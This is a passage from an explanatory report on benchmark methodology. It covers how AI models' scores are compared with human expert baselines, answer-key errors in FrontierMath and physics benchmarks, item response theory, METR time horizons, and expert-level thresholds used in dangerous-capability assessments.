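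The best human baseline for Diamond is therefore OpenAI's, although little is known about how it was collected. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs and that its o1 model beat them. The experts' score of just under 70% comes from a news report reposted as Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. If each question received one answer, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone would be about 6 percentage points.

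In 2024, the choice of expert baseline determined whether OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts. It scored 77.3% on a single attempt, which is above the baselines of 65%, 70% and 74% but below the one of 81.3%. The choice no longer affects whether the leading models outscore experts, since they beat all four baselines by at least 14 points.

### FrontierMath: from 1 error in 20 to 42%

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, November 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, an estimate that later rose.

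| Date | Share of problems | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Errors found in second reviews of a subsample |
| October 2025 | 7% | Estimated errors in the original release |
| May 2026 | About a third | Fatal errors flagged in an AI-assisted review |
| June 2026 | 42% | Problems corrected or removed |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), and the May figure comes from a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The final count is in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Of the 350 problems, including 50 exceptionally hard ones known as Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

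The reviewers must have missed most of the errors, because bad luck in choosing the subsample can't explain the original estimate. If 42% of the problems were faulty, reviewers who recognised every fault would find at most one faulty problem in a random subsample of 20 less than once in 3,000 tries. Errors are easy to miss in a written solution to a problem that takes a specialist hours or days, because a reviewer who follows the author's argument step by step may accept the same false step.

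Having people solve the problems independently would have been a stronger check, but Epoch AI has not reported any group doing this for the whole set. The MIT competition covered only 23 problems. Even at four hours per problem, attempting all 350 once would take specialists 1,400 hours, and a failed attempt would not show whether the problem was faulty or just too hard.

The errors also undermine some earlier conclusions about models. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in the main set had been solved by at least one model, and estimated that this share would stay below 70% even with repeated attempts. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The audit later corrected or removed 128 of the main set's 300 problems, or 43%. Many of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers in the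 key.

After the audit, scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. One would expect this if errors in the answer key lowered every model's score by about the same proportion. FrontierMath's answers are very hard to guess, so a model almost never matches a wrong one by luck. If 30% of the answer key is wrong, models that can solve 60% and 50% of the sound problems will score 42% and 35%. The models are still in the right order, but their scores are much too low to compare with 100% or with the scores of people who took a corrected version.

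### Finding the faulty items

Two experts per question are too few to separate hard questions from faulty ones. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had eight chemists answer 600 multiple-choice questions without seeing the papers they were based on. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94% of the questions.

At least five of the eight chemists, working independently, agreed with the official answer on 94% of the 600 questions. A wrong answer would rarely get that much agreement, so most of these questions are probably sound, even though up to three chemists may have missed any one of them. The other 36 questions are the ones to check first. The agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that chemists commonly share, and the 600 came from questions that an AI judge had already approved.

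Using eight experts per question is too expensive for most benchmarks, so many audits start with the questions that strong models miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two answer-key errors among the 25 such questions in a high-school exam, and none in two other exams. The remaining questions were hard, or depended on a picture or another question that the models could not see.

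Land and Bikel make this search more systematic with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They model the probability that a test-taker matches the key on an item as

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, and *a* sets how steeply. A very weak test-taker matches the key with probability *c* and a very strong one with probability *d*. The search has three steps:

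1. Estimate each model's ability from items on which better models do better.
2. Fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0.
3. Flag the item if the second curve fits better, because this means that stronger models are less likely to match the key.

Answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks were used to find the 200 most suspicious items, and 95% of these had wrong labels. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with each label did nearly as well (91.5%), so an evaluator with only a few strong models can still use this approach. However, GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by weighing other models' judgements, so both percentages partly measure agreement among models.

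Diamond was one of the seven benchmarks, but Land and Bikel counted all its official answers as correct when measuring the method's accuracy, because judging them takes subject expertise. On very hard questions, strong models may all choose the same wrong answer because they share a gap in knowledge. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* notes that its seven runs could agree on a wrong answer for the same reason. Of the three Diamond questions it checked by hand, one probably had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one merely listed the same wrong option twice.

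*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistics only to choose which questions experts should review. Models that answer a sound question correctly usually do well on the rest of the test. The method flags 50 questions that fit this pattern badly, and an expert found that 16 of them were invalid and remained after the earlier corrections in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*.

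Reviewing only the questions a model missed finds errors in the answer key that lowered its score but not those that raised it, so the corrected score will be somewhat too high. Evaluators should also review a random sample of the model's answers that were marked correct. Experts should write down their own answers before they see the key or the model's reply.

### Audits of other benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six benchmarks in their field. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four of the benchmarks and had physics PhD students review the 250 it failed. The students blamed the question or the official answer in 143 cases, the grading program in 95, and the model in only 12.

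Some of the errors are easy to see. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but the official answer is −√2. The right answer is 2 − √2, and the question writer seems to have made an arithmetic error in the last line. Another question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives neither its speed nor the distance. On a third, the grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6*P*/18.

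The rise in scores after the audit is weaker evidence that the removed questions were faulty than it looks. On the text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. The reviewers had removed 86 questions that the model failed in an earlier run. If it had failed all 86 again, removing them would have raised its score to about 82% even if none of them was faulty.

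The evidence that the questions were faulty therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed about the cause on 29% of them, and a third review settled each disagreement. Most disagreements were over whether the question or the grading program was at fault, which doesn't affect whether the model was wrong. But the reviewers also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which could have swayed them in the model's favour.

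The results for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, are more convincing. Specialists checked all 50, whether or not the model had failed them, and were told to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method. The repairs may have made some questions easier by stating assumptions that a physicist would have had to work out, although the reviewers aimed to add only what was needed for a unique answer.

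| Benchmark | Share with faults | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | 60% | Faulty questions or official answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only physics | 43% or more | The same, among questions the model failed |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 38% | Faulty questions, in the 56 of 70 checked |
| PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics, PHYBench | 26%, 18% and 13% or more | Faulty questions or official answers, among those the model failed |
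| Omni-MATH | 5.6% | Problems that are unsolvable as written or that a grading program can't check |
| MMLU | 6.7% | Errors in the answer key |

The rate for Humanity's Last Exam is much higher than the 15.4% disagreement its reviewers reported across all subjects. Physics questions may be worse than average, but the benchmark also accepted only questions that models had failed, which favours questions with wrong answers in the key.

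Omni-MATH's rate is low partly because its auditors did not check the official answers. Ballon and colleagues had a mathematician read all 4,428 problems for missing pictures, missing information and requests for proofs. They edited 14.6% of the problems, often just to fix formatting. They later examined 100 cases in which two programs graded GPT-5's answers differently, and found that 11 had wrong or incomplete official answers and three had badly posed questions. They had picked these cases because the grades differed, so 11% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

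The MMLU figure comes from an earlier audit cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning. The errors are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics, so the ceiling is lower in those subjects than for MMLU as a whole. A model's low score in virology may be due more to errors in the answer key than to gaps in its knowledge of viruses.

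## Comparing a model's score with the human score

Before claiming that a model matches or beats people, an evaluator has to check that both were given the same test under similar conditions, even if the answer key is sound and the human score was carefully collected.

| What to match or report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Items | People answered an easier sample than the model did |
| Instructions and practice | One side knew what counted as a right answer and the other had to guess |
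| Tools | The model ran code while people worked without a calculator |
| Tries | The model kept its best attempt and people had only one |
| Scoring | A lenient grader marked the model and a strict one marked people |
| Time and cost | One side spent far more, and nobody reported it |

A model allowed three tries can score far higher than people allowed one, even if their ability is the same. Someone who solves a problem 70% of the time will solve it at least once in three independent tries 97% of the time.

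It is easiest to score models and people in the same way when people already compete at the task. Epoch AI gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded models' solutions by the criteria they used for human contestants. Time and cost are much harder to match, because models usually work faster than people and their costs depend on how much reasoning they do. The evaluator should report time and cost for both the model and the people, since beating specialists at $2 per question is a different achievement from beating them at $2,000.

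### Performance and competence

Conditions matter because a test-taker can know something and still fail to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when asked to use that knowledge). Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to know that things fall. They still drop their toys, apparently because they can't control their hands well.

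Removing such obstacles can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. This result is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fairer, with examples from computer vision:

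1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a vision model mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of the models, the changes needed to fool them also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
2. Give people the machine's limits. Some models label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the models more often than chance would predict.
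3. Adapt the task to each side. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Models' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but it collapsed in the same way on patches chosen to suit models.

Firestone's review describes one gap between people and machines that these considerations don't explain. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and blurry human eyesight couldn't explain why people did better. Those networks are now very old, but the reasoning is still a good example of how to interpret a failure.

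Andrew Lampinen's study of nested sentences applied the same idea to language models. In "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", for example, the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than models did, according to Millière and Rathkopf (2024) in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences.

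Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, to stand in for the guidance people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, and also handled sentences nested more deeply than any given to people. The original gap was therefore not good evidence that models lacked the grammar. The result on the deeper sentences doesn't show that models beat people there, because people weren't tested on them.

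*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that the distinction also applies to successes, since a model can reach high accuracy through shallow shortcuts. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) notes that several earlier studies of nested sentences did not control for plausibility, which may have offered one such shortcut. If a sentence mentions a dog, a cat and chasing, a reader can guess who chased whom without working out the grammar.

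### How far should the conditions match?

Later studies support Lampinen's main point but disagree about what counts as a fair match. For example, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked people and models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical, and concluded that the models did little better than chance and tended to answer "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, pointed out that people had pressed one of two keys while models had answered freely. When they gave four models the exact prompt that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people. The two older models stayed near chance.

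*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objects to how Hu and colleagues scored the models' answers. The models were supposed to reply "C" for correct or "N" for incorrect, but Hu and colleagues accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a right answer. A person would probably not get credit for that answer. The reply doesn't give the number of such answers, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

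Leivada and colleagues objected more strongly to a second analysis, in which Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that two older models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. On most constructions, the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical version almost every time. But when Leivada and colleagues used the probabilities to classify sentences one at a time, even the best cutoff classified only 58% to 60% of them correctly. People had only judged single sentences, which is a different task from choosing between two. The paired results therefore show that the models had learned something about grammar, but not how they compare with people.

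Matching can also lower the human score. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, revisited a test with short puzzles about who kissed, hugged or avoided whom. Half of the 120 participants saw the statement and the question together, while the rest saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

| Test-taker | Accuracy |
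|---|---|
| People who could reread | 85% |
| People who could not reread | 73% |
| Falcon 180B | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1 | 100% |

People who could reread a statement seem the closer match to a language model, which has the whole statement available when it answers. These people beat GPT-4. Only o1 beat people both when they could reread and when they could not. Goldberg and colleagues consider reading without going back the more natural test of comprehension, and conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well people do.

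Conditions differed even more in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), a study of seven kinds of confusing sentence. People saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and then had five seconds to answer a question, with late answers counted as wrong. On doubly nested sentences, people scored 32% and GPT-5 scored 98%. The experiment suits research on how people process sentences as they hear or read them, but it can't show that GPT-5 understands such sentences three times as well as a person who can reread them.

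Generous test conditions are suitable for measuring what people can do. To compare people with a model in a particular job, the evaluator should reproduce the conditions of that job, even if they favour one side. For example, a company deciding whether to replace hurried staff with a model needs to know how well those staff perform when hurried.

### Could luck explain the gap?

Suppose a model scores 96% on 1,000 items and people score 95% on 100. The standard errors are about 0.6 points for the model and 2.2 for people, and the standard error of the gap is

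√(0.6² + 2.2²) ≈ 2.3 points.

The model scores one point higher than the humans, with a 95% interval from about 3.4 points lower to 5.4 points higher. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human score. Testing the model on 10,000 items would reduce the standard error of the gap only to 2.2 points, while testing people on 1,000 items would reduce it to 0.9. For a one-point gap to be twice its standard error, the model and the people would each need to answer about 3,400 items. These figures account only for chance in the choice of items, so differences between the people tested would widen the interval.

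The result also does not show that the model matches people, because a difference of three points in either direction would fit the data. An evaluator who wants to claim a match should decide how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. If the margin is three points, this test is too small to establish a match.

Giving both sides the same items ensures that neither gets an easier sample, but it doesn't always make the gap more precise. Let *b* be the number of items that only the model gets right and *c* the number that only people get right. With *n* items, the standard error of the gap is

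√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Suppose the model misses 4 of 100 items and people miss 5 of the same 100. If they share three misses, people alone miss two items (*b* = 2), the model alone misses one (*c* = 1), and the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.7 points. If they share none, *b* is 5, *c* is 4, and the standard error rises to 3.0 points.

### The human-normalised score

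Some researchers express a model's result as a share of human performance, after subtracting what guessing would earn:

human-normalised score = (model − chance)/(human − chance).

Dividing a model's margin over chance by the human margin over chance gives its score as a percentage of human performance. Guessing gives 0% and matching the human score gives 100%. The formula resembles the chance-corrected score, but uses the human score in place of a perfect score, so the result depends heavily on which people took the test. On GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25% on average, non-experts scored 34% and experts scored 65%. A model that scores 39% would reach 14/9, or 156%, of non-expert performance and 14/40, or 35%, of expert performance.

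The score is also very unstable when people do only slightly better than chance. If the human score of 34% were really 32%, the model's result would rise from 156% to 200%, and if it were 36%, the result would fall to 127%. This instability also affects averages across tests. A model with 156% on one test and 44% on another averages 100%, although it is far behind people on the second.

When people score below chance, the formula gives less accurate models higher scores. Amouyal and colleagues, for example, use the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and ask whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer is "no", but most people say "yes". On sentences like this, people scored 13%, GPT-5 scored 32% and o3 scored 49%, and chance is 50%. The human-normalised scores are about 49% for GPT-5 and 3% for o3. A model that got every question wrong would get 136%.

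The simplest remedy is to publish the chance level, the human score and the model's score separately. Readers can then calculate the ratio and still see all three numbers, which they couldn't work out from the ratio alone.

### Memorised items

Test items and their answers often end up online, where AI developers collect training data. A model that has memorised some answers will score higher than it would on new items, but the scores of people who have never seen the test won't change. This makes memorisation especially harmful to comparisons with people.

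Ivanova recounts that by 2020, language models scored over 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, introduced in 2012. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the test-taker has to say what is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer. The original set has fewer than 300 items, all now freely available online, so a high score may reflect memorisation and no longer shows that a model can handle new items. Simple word associations also gave away the answers to more than 10% of the items.

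Fresh items written in the same way can reveal memorisation, especially if they were written after the developer collected its training data. People should also take the fresh items, in case they are harder than the old ones. A model that has memorised 30% of the old items and can solve 60% of the others would score 72% on the old items, but only about 60% on equally hard fresh ones.

| | Old items | Fresh items | Change |
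|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 72% | 58% | −14 points |
| People | 70% | 68% | −2 points |

The model scores two points higher than people on the old items and ten points lower on the fresh ones. Judging by people's scores, the fresh items are about two points harder, so memorisation could account for the remaining 12 points or so of the model's drop.

Altering old items takes less work than writing new ones, but the changes have to be large enough to keep a model from relying on memory. Ivanova warns that a model might still answer correctly after "trophy" is replaced with "prize", because the two words are closely associated. Larger changes can make an item harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the test-taker sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Webb and colleagues had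 found that models did as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models of the time did badly without running code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the rearranged alphabet. An evaluator could check this reply by testing the counting on its own or by letting the models run code. If a model can count in the new alphabet but still fails the puzzles, the original explanation becomes more convincing.

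### Which items each side misses

People and a model can have the same average score even if they fail on completely different items. Suppose both score 80% on 100 items. They might get the same 20 wrong, or have no errors in common. A person checking the model's answers would probably overlook most of its mistakes in the first case, but could catch all of them in the second.

If a model and a human each scored 80% and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the items and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects the actual agreement for this chance agreement, just as the chance-corrected score corrects accuracy for guessing.

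Agreement here means that the model and the human are both right or both wrong on an item, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 items. If they miss the same 20, kappa is 1. If they have no misses in common, they agree on 60% of the items, which is less than the 68% expected by chance, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32, or −0.25. Calculating kappa requires human results for each item, which is another reason to publish them.

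Amouyal and colleagues' results show how much averages can hide. Across all seven kinds of sentence, people averaged 28% and GPT-5 averaged 66%. Four of the kinds were "garden-path" sentences, which, like the one about the deer, lead readers towards a wrong interpretation.

| | Garden-path sentences | Other confusing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 47% | 94% |

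People found garden-path sentences and the other sentences about equally hard, while nearly all of GPT-5's errors were on garden-path sentences. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other sentences strain working memory, which models have more of, while garden-path sentences require abandoning a mistaken interpretation, but they have not tested this explanation. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 averaged about 89%, and all of the improvement came from garden-path sentences. The pattern of errors can change with a model's settings, so evaluators should measure it at the settings people will use.

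Making different errors from people is not evidence that a model lacks the skill. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model may have learned to add reliably by a different method from the one people use. But its mistakes will then be harder to predict from our experience with people. A person who can solve graduate-level chemistry problems can almost certainly count the mugs in a picture, but a model that can solve those problems may miscount the mugs.

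### Measuring tasks in human time

When models outscore experts on most short questions, evaluators need other ways to compare them with people. METR, an independent AI evaluator, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
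2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task. It can be written as *P* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *P* is the probability of success, σ is the S-shaped function used in item response theory, and *β* sets how steeply success declines.

When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%, so the model should succeed half the time on tasks of length *h*. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

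METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

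Time horizons have no maximum, so they can keep rising long after accuracy on a fixed test would have reached its ceiling. They also use a unit that everyone understands. However, human times become harder to measure as tasks get longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

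Other benchmarks with long tasks face the same problem. MirrorCode asks models to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, estimated on Epoch AI's podcast that the hardest task models could definitely do would take a human several weeks, but he called this an extremely speculative personal guess.

The people METR timed lacked the background an established employee would have, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work takes an expert. Leaving out failed attempts makes the figures too low, because people who gave up after eight hours don't lengthen the average. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy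 than any single horizon. The trend could still be biased if more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The same increase in human time does not always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for models hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

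### Placing groups of people on a scale of models

A second approach combines many benchmarks into one scale. A method called the Rosetta Stone, which is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses models' benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. It can compare models that never took the same test, but the numbers mean little by themselves. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone scale by treating each group as if it were a model.

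| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Experts in the subject | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

The scale makes an abstract number easier to understand by comparing it with human performance, and it extends to benchmarks that a group never took. But most of the groups have only two to four human scores, and these come from very different studies. The committees' FrontierMath score is the 35% that all the teams at MIT achieved between them. The experts' MMLU score is an estimate. The top performers' position depends on one champion's result on the GeoBench benchmark and one gold medallist's score on a set of mathematics problems. The mathematics score covers problems of every level, but the Lab used it for the hardest level alone, which probably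 makes top performers look too capable.

The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The Lab left out 8 of the 38, mostly ones that people find easy. When it put them back, average people ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the method rated as difficult because models used to fail them, while generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. A single scale requires people and models to find roughly the same things difficult, and their errors often show that they don't.

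The Lab's estimates support only the claim that models had reached experts' accuracy on certain technical tests with clear answers. The Lab itself says the estimates don't show that a model could replace an expert. Its forecast that models will reach the top performers' level around October 2027 is based on very few human scores.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A third approach is to drop the human score and use problems that no person has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

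Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. At that rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes were not flukes, because it resolved one of the conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, counting later attempts under varying conditions. With only one attempt per model, two successes against none could easily be luck. The other models might also succeed occasionally with more attempts. Given extra attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures (about 7%), at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. That result is not comparable with the other models' scores, because they did not get the extra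 attempts.

Open problems avoid several faults of ordinary benchmarks. Lean checks each proof, so grading doesn't depend on an answer key that might contain errors. A model also can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. Once someone publishes a proof, later models could memorise it, so later comparisons will have to leave out conjectures resolved before a model's training data ends. Fixing the list in advance also shows which problems a model failed to solve. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders usually don't know how many others it tried.

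Evaluators lose any measure of how a model compares with a particular person. A score of 0% does not show that a model is worse than mathematicians, since a good mathematician with 72 hours would almost certainly score 0% too. A success shows that the model did something no one had managed before, but this is less impressive if the conjecture has received little attention. The score may also understate a model's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. The highest possible score is unknown, since some of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

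The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, keeps one human reference point by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Each problem is therefore known to be solvable, and its author knows roughly how hard it was. In the second round, expert referees graded proofs from four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could also judge how original and well explained a proof was, which Lean can't, but they have to repeat that work for every new system.

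## Judging dangerous capability and safe behaviour against these reference points

Developers also use expert scores as warning levels. They test new models on questions about growing viruses or breaking into computers, and if a model matches specialists, they study it more closely or strengthen its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that people often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence in chemistry and biology. Comparing a model with experts helps in judging danger only if several further assumptions hold, and researchers have tested some of them.

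### Expert scores as warning levels

Anthropic's safety policy sets two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, both defined in relation to people. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports the same conclusion for that model. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that counted against CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

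Test scores inform the judgement, although neither level is a percentage on a test. According to METR (2026), companies could until recently cite models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks to help rule out risks. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so companies can no longer use them this way.

One response is to compare models with better experts. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task in which models predict what a biological sequence does. Mythos Preview's average result was above the 75th percentile of people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Another response is to ask whether models can replace expert researchers or substantially speed them up. Anthropic's assessment now focuses on this question, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos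 5.1. Tests of research judgement such as TASTE and TasteVal, or measurements of time horizons, come closer to measuring this than a quiz does.

In cybersecurity, the reference points are more often other models. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card says that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and that Anthropic saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The comparison ranks the models but doesn't show how dangerous they are. The statement about offensive capabilities does address danger, but it rests on Anthropic's judgement.

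Crossing a warning level usually changes who can use a model and under what safeguards, rather than whether the developer releases it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

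McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of how a developer could combine an expert score with other evidence. Before testing, the developer tells the British and American government AI institutes what would make it raise the model's risk tier. At least three of these five conditions must hold:

- The model scores above the expert average on two or more chemical and biological benchmarks.
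- Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help.
- Testers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the next level of safeguards.

Beating experts counts towards the decision but isn't enough on its own. Registering the conditions in advance makes it harder to move the threshold after a model has passed it.

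### From a test score to a danger

The argument from an expert-level score to a danger has four links:

1. The model outscores experts on a test.
2. It has the knowledge that the dangerous work requires.
3. A novice who uses it can do things that they could not do otherwise.
4. Harm therefore becomes likelier.

The Virology Capabilities Test is useful for examining the first two. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed them, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a format for this and similar tests in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

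| Test-taker | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 22.2% |
| Novices with the internet and mid-2025 models | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |

The first three scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from *Section 2*. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

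All-or-nothing marking understates the experts' accuracy on individual statements. Suppose every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who judged about 74% of statements correctly would get all five right 22% of the time, and someone who judged about 89% correctly would do so 57% of the time. Mythos Preview's score is more than two and a half times the experts', but its lead on individual statements might be only about 15 percentage points. The novices' 5.1% may be no better than guessing, since someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time.

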